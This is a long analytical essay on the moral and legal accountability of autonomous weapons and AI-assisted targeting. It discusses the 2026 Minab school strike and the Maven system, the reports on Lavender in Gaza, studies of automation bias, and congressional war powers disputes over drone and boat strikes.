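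Burri gives a more practical reply to the related claim that no set of rules can replace moral judgement. A machine need not make moral judgements if "a conscientious human commanding officer", in words quoted by Arandjelović, deploys it only where it can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. The reasons for each killing would then be the commander's. If she sends the weapon into a stretch of sea that contains only enemy submarines, she knows beforehand why it may attack any submarine there. Knowing the reasons beforehand is harder in a town, where a good reason to kill one person may not apply to his neighbour. Even at sea, Sparrow points out, a warship too badly damaged to fight may look like a working one on radar. Burri claims only that such weapons could "almost exclusively" cause permissible harm, so a commander would still have to account for the exceptions.

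The objection also seems to rest on high expectations of human soldiers. Heller argues that most soldiers in a firefight want to survive and have no time to think about the value of the life they are taking. He believes stress and anger in combat do far more harm than compassion does good. Arandjelović doubts that many soldiers understand the moral case for the war they are fighting, since they have usually left that decision to others. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped write the original objection, add that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to use the machine instead.

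But some motives in this comparison are worse than others. A soldier could give fear for his life as a reason to the man he kills, as in Nagel's example of the bayonet, but he could not give rage. Replacing soldiers would remove both motives. The comparison shows that soldiers often kill without noble reasons, but they usually have some reason that a court can examine and, if necessary, condemn.

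Burri herself grants part of the objection. Arandjelović quotes her as saying that when a soldier fighting for a just cause faces very little risk, the morally best killing is one in which he feels the weight of the decision. This seems to favour a remotely piloted drone over an autonomous weapon when both could do the job, because a drone operator can make the decision without being in danger.

### The people who run the system

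Renic and Schwarz are less concerned with the machine's lack of motives than with its effect on people. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked how ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. He identified three processes that weaken their moral restraint:

- **Authorisation.** People let the approval of an authority replace their own judgement.
- **Routinisation.** They concentrate on the details of a repeated task and have fewer occasions to ask whether it is right.
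- **Dehumanisation.** They stop regarding the victims as people to whom moral rules apply.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three. Commanders and operators may defer to software they do not understand, each person may handle only a small technical task, and they may see the people they kill only as data.

Their evidence comes from earlier wars. In Vietnam, American leaders measured success by counting enemy dead, which a medic later described as "a real incentivizing of death". American officials first justified targeted drone killings as a way to reach confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but their standards fell as the killing became routine. President Obama later said that the machinery "started becoming too easy" and that he had to remind everyone involved "this isn't target practice". An intelligence source said that analysts eventually stopped using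 the real names of the people they were tracking.

Renic and Schwarz take some of their other examples from colonial wars and the Nazi camps, but they deny that autonomous weapons are morally close to genocide. None of this evidence concerns autonomous weapons. The body count was a bad measure of success that people pursued with ordinary weapons. Renic and Schwarz also say that dehumanisation in the drone programme occurred mainly among policymakers, while many accounts describe the psychological strain of carrying out the strikes. The evidence therefore supports a narrower worry that officials may relax their standards once killing becomes easy. If they do, the reasons they gave for introducing a weapon may no longer match how the army uses it.

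The software may change too. Renic and Schwarz accept that people are ultimately behind everything an autonomous weapon does, but they think calling it a tool leaves out how such tools work. Engineers both program and train the software, and they update it often, so Burri's conscientious commander would have to keep checking that the weapon still behaves as it did when she judged it safe.

### An invented example: 500 engagements

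The figures in this example are invented. An army plans 500 engagements in a district of 10,000 civilians and expects to kill one person in each. It can send soldiers, who would kill the wrong person 4% of the time, or an autonomous weapon, which would do so 2% of the time.

| | Soldiers | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 500 | 500 |
| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Civilians wrongly killed | 20 | 10 |
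| Average risk to each civilian | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The army has a strong justification in advance for choosing the weapon, because it expects to spare ten innocent people. If errors are equally likely to harm any resident, the army can also tell each one that the weapon halves his risk. This is close to the kind of reason Nagel wanted, because the army can give it to each person separately. The weapon also meets Simpson and Müller's condition that it endanger civilians less than soldiers would.

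The justification could fail if the weapon is so cheap and convenient that the army carries out 1,000 engagements instead of 500. It would then kill 20 civilians by mistake, as many as the soldiers would have. The justification could also fail if the errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose the army keeps to 500 engagements, but all ten civilians killed by mistake are among the 500 farmers in the district who carry long metal tubes. Each of these farmers would face a 1 in 50 risk, ten times higher than with soldiers, even though the total number of deaths had halved. The army could not tell them that it had chosen the weapon for their safety.

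Sparrow would add that even a sincere preference for the weapon is not meaningful consent, because the residents must choose between two dangers that they probably did nothing to create. He also objects to using human error rates as the standard. An army that deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. He is clearly right about deliberate and negligent killing. But suppose that no feasible precaution could prevent either the weapon's ten errors or the soldiers' twenty. Choosing the lower number then seems reasonable, though the army would first have to show that its errors really were unavoidable.

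Suppose the farmer with the metal tube was one of the ten, and an officer visits his family. She can tell them what the camera detected and why the army chose the weapon. She can admit that he was not a fighter, apologise and offer compensation. But she cannot give them a reason for killing him, because there was none. A soldier who had made the same mistake could not have given them a reason either, although he could have told them what he thought he saw.

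The lower error rate may not comfort the family. The ten people whom the weapon killed need not be among the twenty whom soldiers would have killed. Nobody can know for certain whether a soldier would have recognised the tube, but if so, the farmer died because the army chose a weapon that was safer for other people.

A defender of the policy could say that the army owes the family nothing more, because the farmer faced a fair risk, lower than under the alternative, and was unlucky. On this view, people who lose a fair lottery cannot complain that someone else won, and any further explanation would only repeat the reasons for holding the lottery. This may satisfy citizens, whose claim is mainly to reasons for the policy.

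However, the army cannot know that the farmer's death was bad luck until someone investigates it. He might have died because an officer used the weapon outside its approved limits, or because an update had made it worse. The justification in advance rests on a prediction about errors, and the army tests that prediction by investigating deaths. If the true error rate is 2% and errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more wrongful deaths in 500 engagements is only about 0.3%. An army that counted every dead man as a fighter would never notice that it had reached 20. Even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths therefore has a reason to examine each one.

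The family has a further claim because the attack treated the farmer as an enemy fighter, and his relatives may have to live with neighbours who believe he was one. Only an inquiry into his own case can correct this, because figures for the whole district don't show whether he was a fighter. He also never agreed to the risk, unlike a patient who accepts the small risk of a medicine.

An army with a sound justification in advance must therefore still account for a wrongful killing afterwards. The justification is part of that account, because it explains why the army exposed the farmer to the risk. The army also owes his family an honest explanation of how he died and an admission that there was no good reason to kill him. Using an autonomous weapon does not prevent an officer from providing both. The weapon's record might even be more reliable than a soldier's memory, though secrecy could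 keep the family from seeing it.

The other 490 engagements are easier to defend. If each of those people was a fighter taking part in the war, the officer can give each family a reason that concerns the person killed, even though the machine could not understand it. But she has to know that the person was a fighter, and she needs evidence beyond the weapon's classification. An army that expects ten wrongful deaths should therefore decide before the first engagement how it will investigate all 500.

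## Does human approval of each target keep responsibility in human hands?

In the invented example, nobody checked each target before the weapon fired. An obvious safeguard is to let software propose targets and require a person to approve every one. That person would have decided that a particular building or man was a legitimate target, could explain the decision, and would deserve blame if it was reckless. Armed forces already use targeting software this way, and an American strike on a school in Iran in 2026 severely tested this safeguard.

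### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Other counts are as high as 175.

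The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, put the site through a series of reviews, and launch crews then fired missiles at a location people had approved.

Most of what the public knows about those reviews comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Pentagon has not released the investigation, so outsiders cannot check the officials' account against the evidence.

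The Iranian school that was struck stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

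The military's records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. Anyone who later looked up the site in that database would not have seen the analyst's notes.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared targets beforehand and many people worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The officials said only that the order left less time to finalise targets.

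Centcom staff fed the outdated entry into the Maven Smart System, along with other possible targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan and coordinate attacks. The officials said that staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in past conflicts, and that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

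Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to the same officials, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. They added that users of such tools often come to rely on them for things the contract does not promise.

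Centcom's civilian-protection team might have looked at the site with different priorities. The Pentagon had built up such teams after the 2021 Kabul drone strike, and their staff mapped where civilians lived and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams, and people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, which the officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and one might not have caught the mistake.

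A separate account is more damaging to senior commanders. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, unnamed sources told CNN that commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. If so, the commanders relied on their target files even though they knew that some were out of date.

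### How much did the software matter?

People had classified the site years earlier and failed to correct the record, and nothing in these accounts shows that artificial intelligence mistook the school for a base. The same kind of mistake happened without AI in May 1999, when an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombing happened because the CIA had misidentified the building and military databases still had the embassy at its old address. The CIA's director publicly explained the error to Congress that July, and the agency later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

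Maven may still have made the mistake at Minab less likely to be caught. Staff who spend hours assembling a list have some opportunity to notice that a naval facility has a football pitch. Faster software removes that opportunity unless commanders use the time it saves for checking, and these commanders seem to have used it to attack more targets. People could also have looked less carefully for old intelligence because they believed Maven would catch it.

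Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. Such a check might have prevented the strike, so removing software from targeting would not necessarily protect civilians. But staff who believed before the strike that Maven already made these checks were relying on a feature it apparently lacked.

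The officials' emphasis on AI also warrants some caution, because "overreliance on AI" is a convenient finding for a military that does not want to name the person who approved the target. Officials who resent the staff cuts also have a reason to stress them. Both factors are plausible, but only the full investigation could show how much each contributed.

### Who has explained the strike, and to whom?

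Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial internal investigation had found American forces likely to blame, according to Stewart and Ali's July 2026 article, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

President Trump gave the public several different accounts. He first suggested that Iran was at fault. In June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. That month he also cited an investigation when he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose. But on 14 July he told Fox News he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

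Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom and ordered the investigation, told members of Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. By then a general from outside Centcom had already submitted his findings to Cooper's command, according to an official who spoke to CNN. The official said the delay was due to layers of earlier mistakes that needed further study. CNN's sources said Centcom had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, even though commanders still attacking Iran could have learned from them.

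The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran produced the fullest public judgment. It reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The mission concluded that the attackers had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Recklessness might not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, though it could be elsewhere. The Department of Defense declined to comment on the report, according to the Los Angeles Times.

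The mission also gave a different reason for the attack. It said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials Bloomberg cited described an old classification of the building. Both accounts could be true, but if planners were trying to kill a commander, they should be able to say who he was and why they thought he was in a school.

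Since September the government has added almost nothing. In October Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. When a reporter asked Hegseth on 20 October what he had to say to the families, he replied that the investigation was continuing and that "when it's time to release it, we will" (transcribed by the journalist Aaron Rupar, 2026).

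The elections passed without a release. On 10 November the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, blocking them for the time being. The articles cited Minab and accused him, among other things, of dismantling the system for protecting civilians, according to Hindustan Times' *Hegseth Survives Impeachment Effort in House*. The latest account, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (22 November 2026), is a Russian summary of reporting by *The Atlantic* and says that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed. No disciplinary action has become public either.

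A provision in the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon still described the investigation as unfinished, and the public would not necessarily see the report once the committee had it.

The military can explain a failure to families when it chooses to. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, and in mid-November a general met separately with at least three of their families to go through the Army's findings. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that one briefing lasted about three hours and that several relatives were still frustrated by a lack of accountability. The American government has not given the families in Minab even that much explanation. The military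 admitted its mistake 19 days after the Kabul strike, but nine months after Minab it had not publicly accepted responsibility.

Human approval of the target at Minab has not led to an explanation, but it also did not leave a responsibility gap like the one in Sparrow's surrender case. People made the relevant decisions, and the investigators have apparently questioned some of them. No machine caused the failure of accountability, because the Pentagon could name who approved the target and say what they knew, but it has stayed silent.

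### Lavender and the 20-second check

Israel's reported use of a program called Lavender in Gaza raises the problem of hurried approval more directly, because the software is said to have picked out people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine*, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to the sources, Lavender used surveillance data to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the program right about 90% of the time, and the army then authorised its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. They said the program sometimes marked police officers, relatives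 of militants, or people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a policeman or a man carrying a militant's old phone.

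The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that attacking it was lawful and allowed by the military's own rules.

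The two sides agree that a database existed and that people were supposed to review its output, but they disagree about what the database did and how seriously people reviewed it. The report is more credible because it relies on six sources who had used the system rather than a single leak, but outsiders can't check their figures. The military's description of its rules doesn't establish what happened either, because officers under pressure may not follow them. A log of how long reviewers spent on each file and how often they rejected one would be better evidence than either account.

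If the sources are right, Lavender resembles Minab in its pace, but its errors arose differently. The Minab record was wrong because it was old, and the software carried the mistake forward. Lavender would have generated new mistakes, at a rate the army knew about and accepted.

### Why people accept what the machine proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a simulated flight task in 1999. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and the others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When the aid gave advice that reliable instruments contradicted, about two in three followed the advice.

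The people who missed events made errors of omission. They did nothing because the machine had not alerted them, much as Centcom staff reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the intelligence was sound. Those who followed bad advice made errors of commission, like an officer who authorises an attack on a man because Lavender has marked him.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether knowing about AI affects how people respond to its advice. They recruited 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received suggestions from a human analyst and others from an AI. The researchers varied how competent each adviser sounded, then checked whether participants changed their answers to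 match the suggestion.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. Task difficulty and participants' self-confidence also mattered. The participants were ordinary adults answering a survey, not trained officers choosing whom to kill, so the experiment is better evidence about who tends to over-trust AI than about how often soldiers do.

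In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested explicit decisions to kill. Across two studies, 558 people imagined operating an armed drone. They briefly saw a series of images labelled as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label of one image and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision. In the first study, accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

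It made some sense for the participants to listen to an adviser who seemed confident, because they had seen the image only for a moment and could not look again. A reviewer with no independent evidence is in much the same position, and telling her to be more sceptical will not help her work out when the machine is wrong.

Research on doctors suggests that expertise helps somewhat in catching a machine's errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six cases with help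 from a language model. Half were given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, whose advice had no deliberate errors. The doctors in both studies worked without the pressure of war, but they could check the advice against X-rays or case notes. Some targeting officers may have less evidence to check.

This doesn't show that people would do better without machines. The radiologists did well when the advice was right, and soldiers without software make terrible mistakes too. An army might save lives by using accurate software even if its officers approved everything the software proposed. But in that case the army should defend the software's error rate as a policy, and not present the officers' approval as a safeguard.

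### The moral crumple zone

A weak check can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, which protects the system and the people who built it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

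Elish's main examples are civilian. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the public discussion then focused on their errors. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but she argues that the automation had left them badly prepared to take over when it disconnected.

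A targeting officer who has 20 seconds to review each file could easily end up in the same position. After a bad strike, the army could point out that she approved the target, and the software company could say that its product only made a recommendation. Her signature would be the clearest evidence in the record, though she might have had less power to prevent the strike than anyone who designed the process.

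So far, the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anyone for Minab. It could still make a crumple zone of an analyst who failed to correct the database, because that person would be easy to name. Such a case can end with one person punished, as when the CIA dismissed a single officer after Belgrade. But if the officials' accounts are right, other people ordered 1,000 strikes in a day, cut the civilian-protection team and ignored the warnings about old intelligence.

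Elish's idea should not excuse every operator. An operator who had time to look at a satellite image and did not bother is at fault, even if her superiors are more at fault. It is harder to tell her apart from one who had no real opportunity to find the mistake.

### When approval is a decision

Approval is a real decision if the person giving it could have recognised a bad target and stopped the attack. That takes time, but no fixed number of seconds is enough for every target. An officer watching live video of tanks firing on her own side may need very little time. But an officer who spent an hour reading the official file on the Minab site would still have read that it belonged to the Revolutionary Guard.

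The reviewer therefore also needs information from a source other than the one she is checking. At Minab, a recent satellite photograph or the note from 2019 might have been enough. With Lavender, a reviewer would have needed to see why the program had marked a man, and to have other evidence to compare with those reasons. If she has only the machine's conclusion, her agreement adds no evidence that the conclusion is right.

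She must also have the authority to stop the strike and be able to use it without ruining her career. Pressure for more targets can take away much of this freedom even if the rules protect it. One of Abraham's sources said superiors constantly demanded more targets and shouted at the staff. If officers reject few targets, they may be afraid to refuse, or the proposed targets may all be good. An army could find out by secretly including some targets it knows to be wrong and seeing how many the officers reject.

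| | Minab, according to unnamed officials | Lavender, according to Abraham's sources | Lavender, according to the Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Software cut much of the work of preparing lists to minutes; time spent on final approval unknown | About 20 seconds per target, by one officer's account | No figure |
| Information | An outdated file, with the 2019 note in another system | Mainly whether the target was a man | An independent examination by an analyst |
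| Chance to refuse | Commanders had warnings about old intelligence but set them aside | Officers could reject a target, but faced pressure to supply more | Analysts had to verify that each target was lawful |

Even a hurried officer bears some responsibility for the attacks she approves, because she chose to sign. If she knows that she is approving them without checking, she is taking part in something reckless and should object. But if her superiors set the pace, they know this too, and they have more power to change the pace. When they turn approval into a formality, much of the responsibility for wrongful deaths passes to them. They can also explain why speed was worth the risk, which the officer with 20 seconds probably cannot.

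Human approval can therefore keep responsibility in human hands even when the person who approved the target is not the one responsible. At Minab, the commanders who reportedly ignored the warnings had a real decision to make, but it is less clear whether the people who approved the school as a target did. Judging them fairly would require knowing who they were, what the file contained, how long they had it, and whether anyone objected. The Pentagon's investigators could ask all of this, but their report remains unpublished.

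## Must a government explain a war in which none of its soldiers is at risk?

The Pentagon can more easily keep the families in Minab waiting because, unlike the families of American soldiers, they cannot vote in American elections. A president who sends soldiers to their deaths usually has to tell the country why. Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger may weaken the pressure to explain, whether a machine or a distant pilot chooses the target.

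### Kant's argument

Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of this pressure in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that citizens would hesitate to consent to a war because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it, repair the damage and live with the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property can go to war without giving up his banquets or his hunting, so he can start one for trivial reasons and leave his diplomats to think up a justification.

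Critics of drones have extended the argument to machines:

1. When a democracy fights, its citizens bear the costs.
2. Citizens who expect to bear those costs will oppose a war unless someone persuades them that it is worth fighting.
3. Leaders who depend on their votes therefore have to explain the war.
4. Unmanned weapons remove the most visible cost, the deaths of the country's own soldiers.
5. Therefore leaders who use such weapons have less need to explain.

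The conclusion is about what leaders can get away with. It does not mean that they owe citizens less of an explanation, because a war fought by machines still kills in the citizens' name and binds those who opposed it. But leaders may neglect their duty to explain the war if nobody presses them to do so.

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) describe several versions of the argument. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps say that drones create a "moral hazard", the temptation to take risks when somebody else will bear the cost. They find it ironic that voters want protection from the harms of war and leaders respond with weapons that make the voters' permission less necessary. P. W. Singer calls unmanned systems "the ultimate break between the public and its military" and mentions earlier breaks, such as the end of the draft and of war taxes and bonds.

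Because of those earlier breaks, step 1 was only partly true before drones arrived. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and since then most Americans have been able to support a war without expecting to fight in it.

### Do soldiers' deaths make leaders explain?

Step 2 is an empirical claim. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies in which citizens of democracies turned against wars with heavy casualties, but Christopher Gelpi and colleagues found that the public will tolerate deaths if it expects the war to succeed. Charles Hyde calls the public's aversion to casualties a myth, but he found strong evidence that politicians and senior officers believe in it. That belief could make them cautious even if it is false.

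The prospect of casualties has not stopped leaders from starting wars. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam and about 4,500 in Iraq. The US government made a public case for each war, as Kant would have expected, but the case for Vietnam relied partly on a naval attack that never took place, and the case for Iraq partly on weapons that did not exist. The prospect of casualties may force leaders to give reasons, but it does not ensure that those reasons are true.

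In an experiment in early 2015, Walsh and Schulzke tested how much difference drones make. They recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each one an invented news story about a planned American attack in Yemen. Depending on the version, the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops, and its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killings or save a foreign government from violent overthrow. Each of the 12 versions had roughly 300 readers. Readers of the drone versions were told that no American personnel would be at risk.

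Readers expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. They preferred drones to ground troops for all four purposes, and to crewed aircraft for every purpose except stopping mass killings. But average support for the other methods was only slightly lower than for drones, which averaged just below "somewhat approve" on a four-point scale. The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women.

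Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could shift a closely divided country toward supporting a war but would not make an unpopular war popular. They think Kaag, Kreps and Singer probably overstate the danger to democracy. The experiment may understate it, though, because participants judged a single planned attack. Casualties may matter more in the third or fourth year of a war, when a government that has lost no soldiers can carry on. The experiment also measured approval, and people may approve of an attack and still want to hear the reasons for it.

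### The 60-day limit

American law gives Congress a chance to demand those reasons. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, after learning that aspects of the wars in South-East Asia had gone ahead without its knowledge. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* explains that a president who sends forces into "hostilities" without authorisation must report this to Congress within 48 hours. He must stop 60 days after the report unless Congress has authorised the fighting, though he can take up to 30 more days to withdraw safely. A president who wants to continue therefore has to ask for a vote, and to win it he has to make a case that his opponents can attack.

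The law does not define "hostilities." The House committee that wrote the law chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict" and could cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. The executive branch soon adopted a narrower meaning. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that hostilities meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy forces. It is doubtful that bombing people who cannot shoot back meets that definition.

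### Libya, 2011

President Obama was the first to rely heavily on this doubt. American forces began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, as part of an international operation to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, and the 60 days ran out on 20 May. The administration neither stopped nor sought a vote. It argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities, for four reasons:

- The mission was limited, and the United States was supporting NATO under a United Nations resolution.
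- American forces faced little danger, partly because none were on the ground.
- For the same reason, the fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- The means were limited to suppressing air defences and occasional strikes by Predator drones.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the government, disagreed, but the president overruled it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that the operations, including drone strikes, were hostilities. The House speaker, John Boehner, warned Obama that he would be breaking the law. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but it also rejected a bill to restrict its funding. The campaign continued until October.

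Congress objected to Obama's legal argument and then failed to stop him. That is more accurate than saying Congress later accepted the argument, as Fouda (2025) does in *Trump administration says War Powers Resolution does not apply to boat strikes*. Even so, the next president who wanted to use the argument had a precedent.

### The boat strikes, 2025

On 2 September 2025 American forces began attacking boats that the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The administration reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the limit fell on 3 November. By then the strikes had killed 64 people, according to Roll Call's *WH: Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits*. Just Security counted 65 deaths in 15 strikes.

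On the day of the deadline, a senior official said the law did not apply because, "even at its broadest", it covered only "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (2025). The strikes came largely from unmanned aircraft launched from ships too far away for the people on the boats to hurt any American. Obama's lawyers had treated low risk as one of four factors, but the Trump administration's argument rested almost entirely on it.

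Just Security makes several objections. In 1973 Congress was trying to end the American bombing of Cambodia, so it is hard to believe it meant to exclude air strikes. The bombers over Cambodia had crews, but later presidents also reported attacks that put no crew at risk, such as the Tomahawk missiles that President Clinton fired at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998. Those attacks were over quickly, so reporting them did not force him to seek a vote. The administration had also told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. It used that claim to justify killing people as enemy fighters, while maintaining that it did not need Congress's permission.

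Congress did little to stop the strikes. The Senate had already voted down a resolution to block them. The Republican chairman of its Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, and the senior Democrat, Jack Reed, wrote twice to Hegseth asking for the orders, the legal opinions and a list of the groups the United States was supposedly fighting. On 31 October they published the letters, and the committee said it had received none of the documents. The Pentagon said it had made several of them available that week.

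The strikes continued, and by 27 October 2026 more than 70 of them had killed at least 240 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*. The government says it is keeping drugs out of the country and preventing overdoses. Critics reply that the fentanyl behind many overdose deaths usually comes overland from Mexico. But the government has offered little evidence that the people it killed were smugglers, so citizens can debate the policy but can hardly check any of the killings.

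### Iran, 2026

The same administration reached the limit again on 1 May 2026, 60 days after it had notified Congress of the war with Iran. This time it could not say that Americans were out of reach, because Iran had already killed six American soldiers in Kuwait and more than 50,000 service members were in the region. President Trump instead relied on the ceasefire, writing to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated" (CBS News, *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"*, 2026). American forces were still blockading Iranian ports, and Hegseth had said they could resume attacks "at the push of a button".

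Trump's letter also said that the threat to American forces "remains significant". In November the administration had argued that the law applied only when Americans were in danger. In May it accepted that they were in danger but argued that the law no longer applied because the shooting had stopped. Both positions can hold only if the law requires both danger to Americans and active fighting, which would let a president avoid its limit whenever either was missing.

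Congress eventually resisted more strongly than it had over the boats. Republicans had blocked more than half a dozen resolutions against the war before the 60-day deadline, according to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*, but the deadline gave some of them a reason to reconsider. Republican Senator John Curtis said he would not support military action past 60 days without a vote. The Senate still blocked another resolution by 50 votes to 47 on 30 April, according to Common Dreams' *'It Needs to End. Now'* (2026).

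On 3 June the House voted to end the war (Scripps News, *House approves war powers resolution, seeking end of US hostilities against Iran*, 2026). The Senate followed on 23 June by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favour (The Week, *Trump vs Congress*, 2026). According to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (2026), this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities. In 2019 both chambers also passed a resolution to end American involvement in a war in Yemen, but that one went to Trump for signature and he vetoed it.

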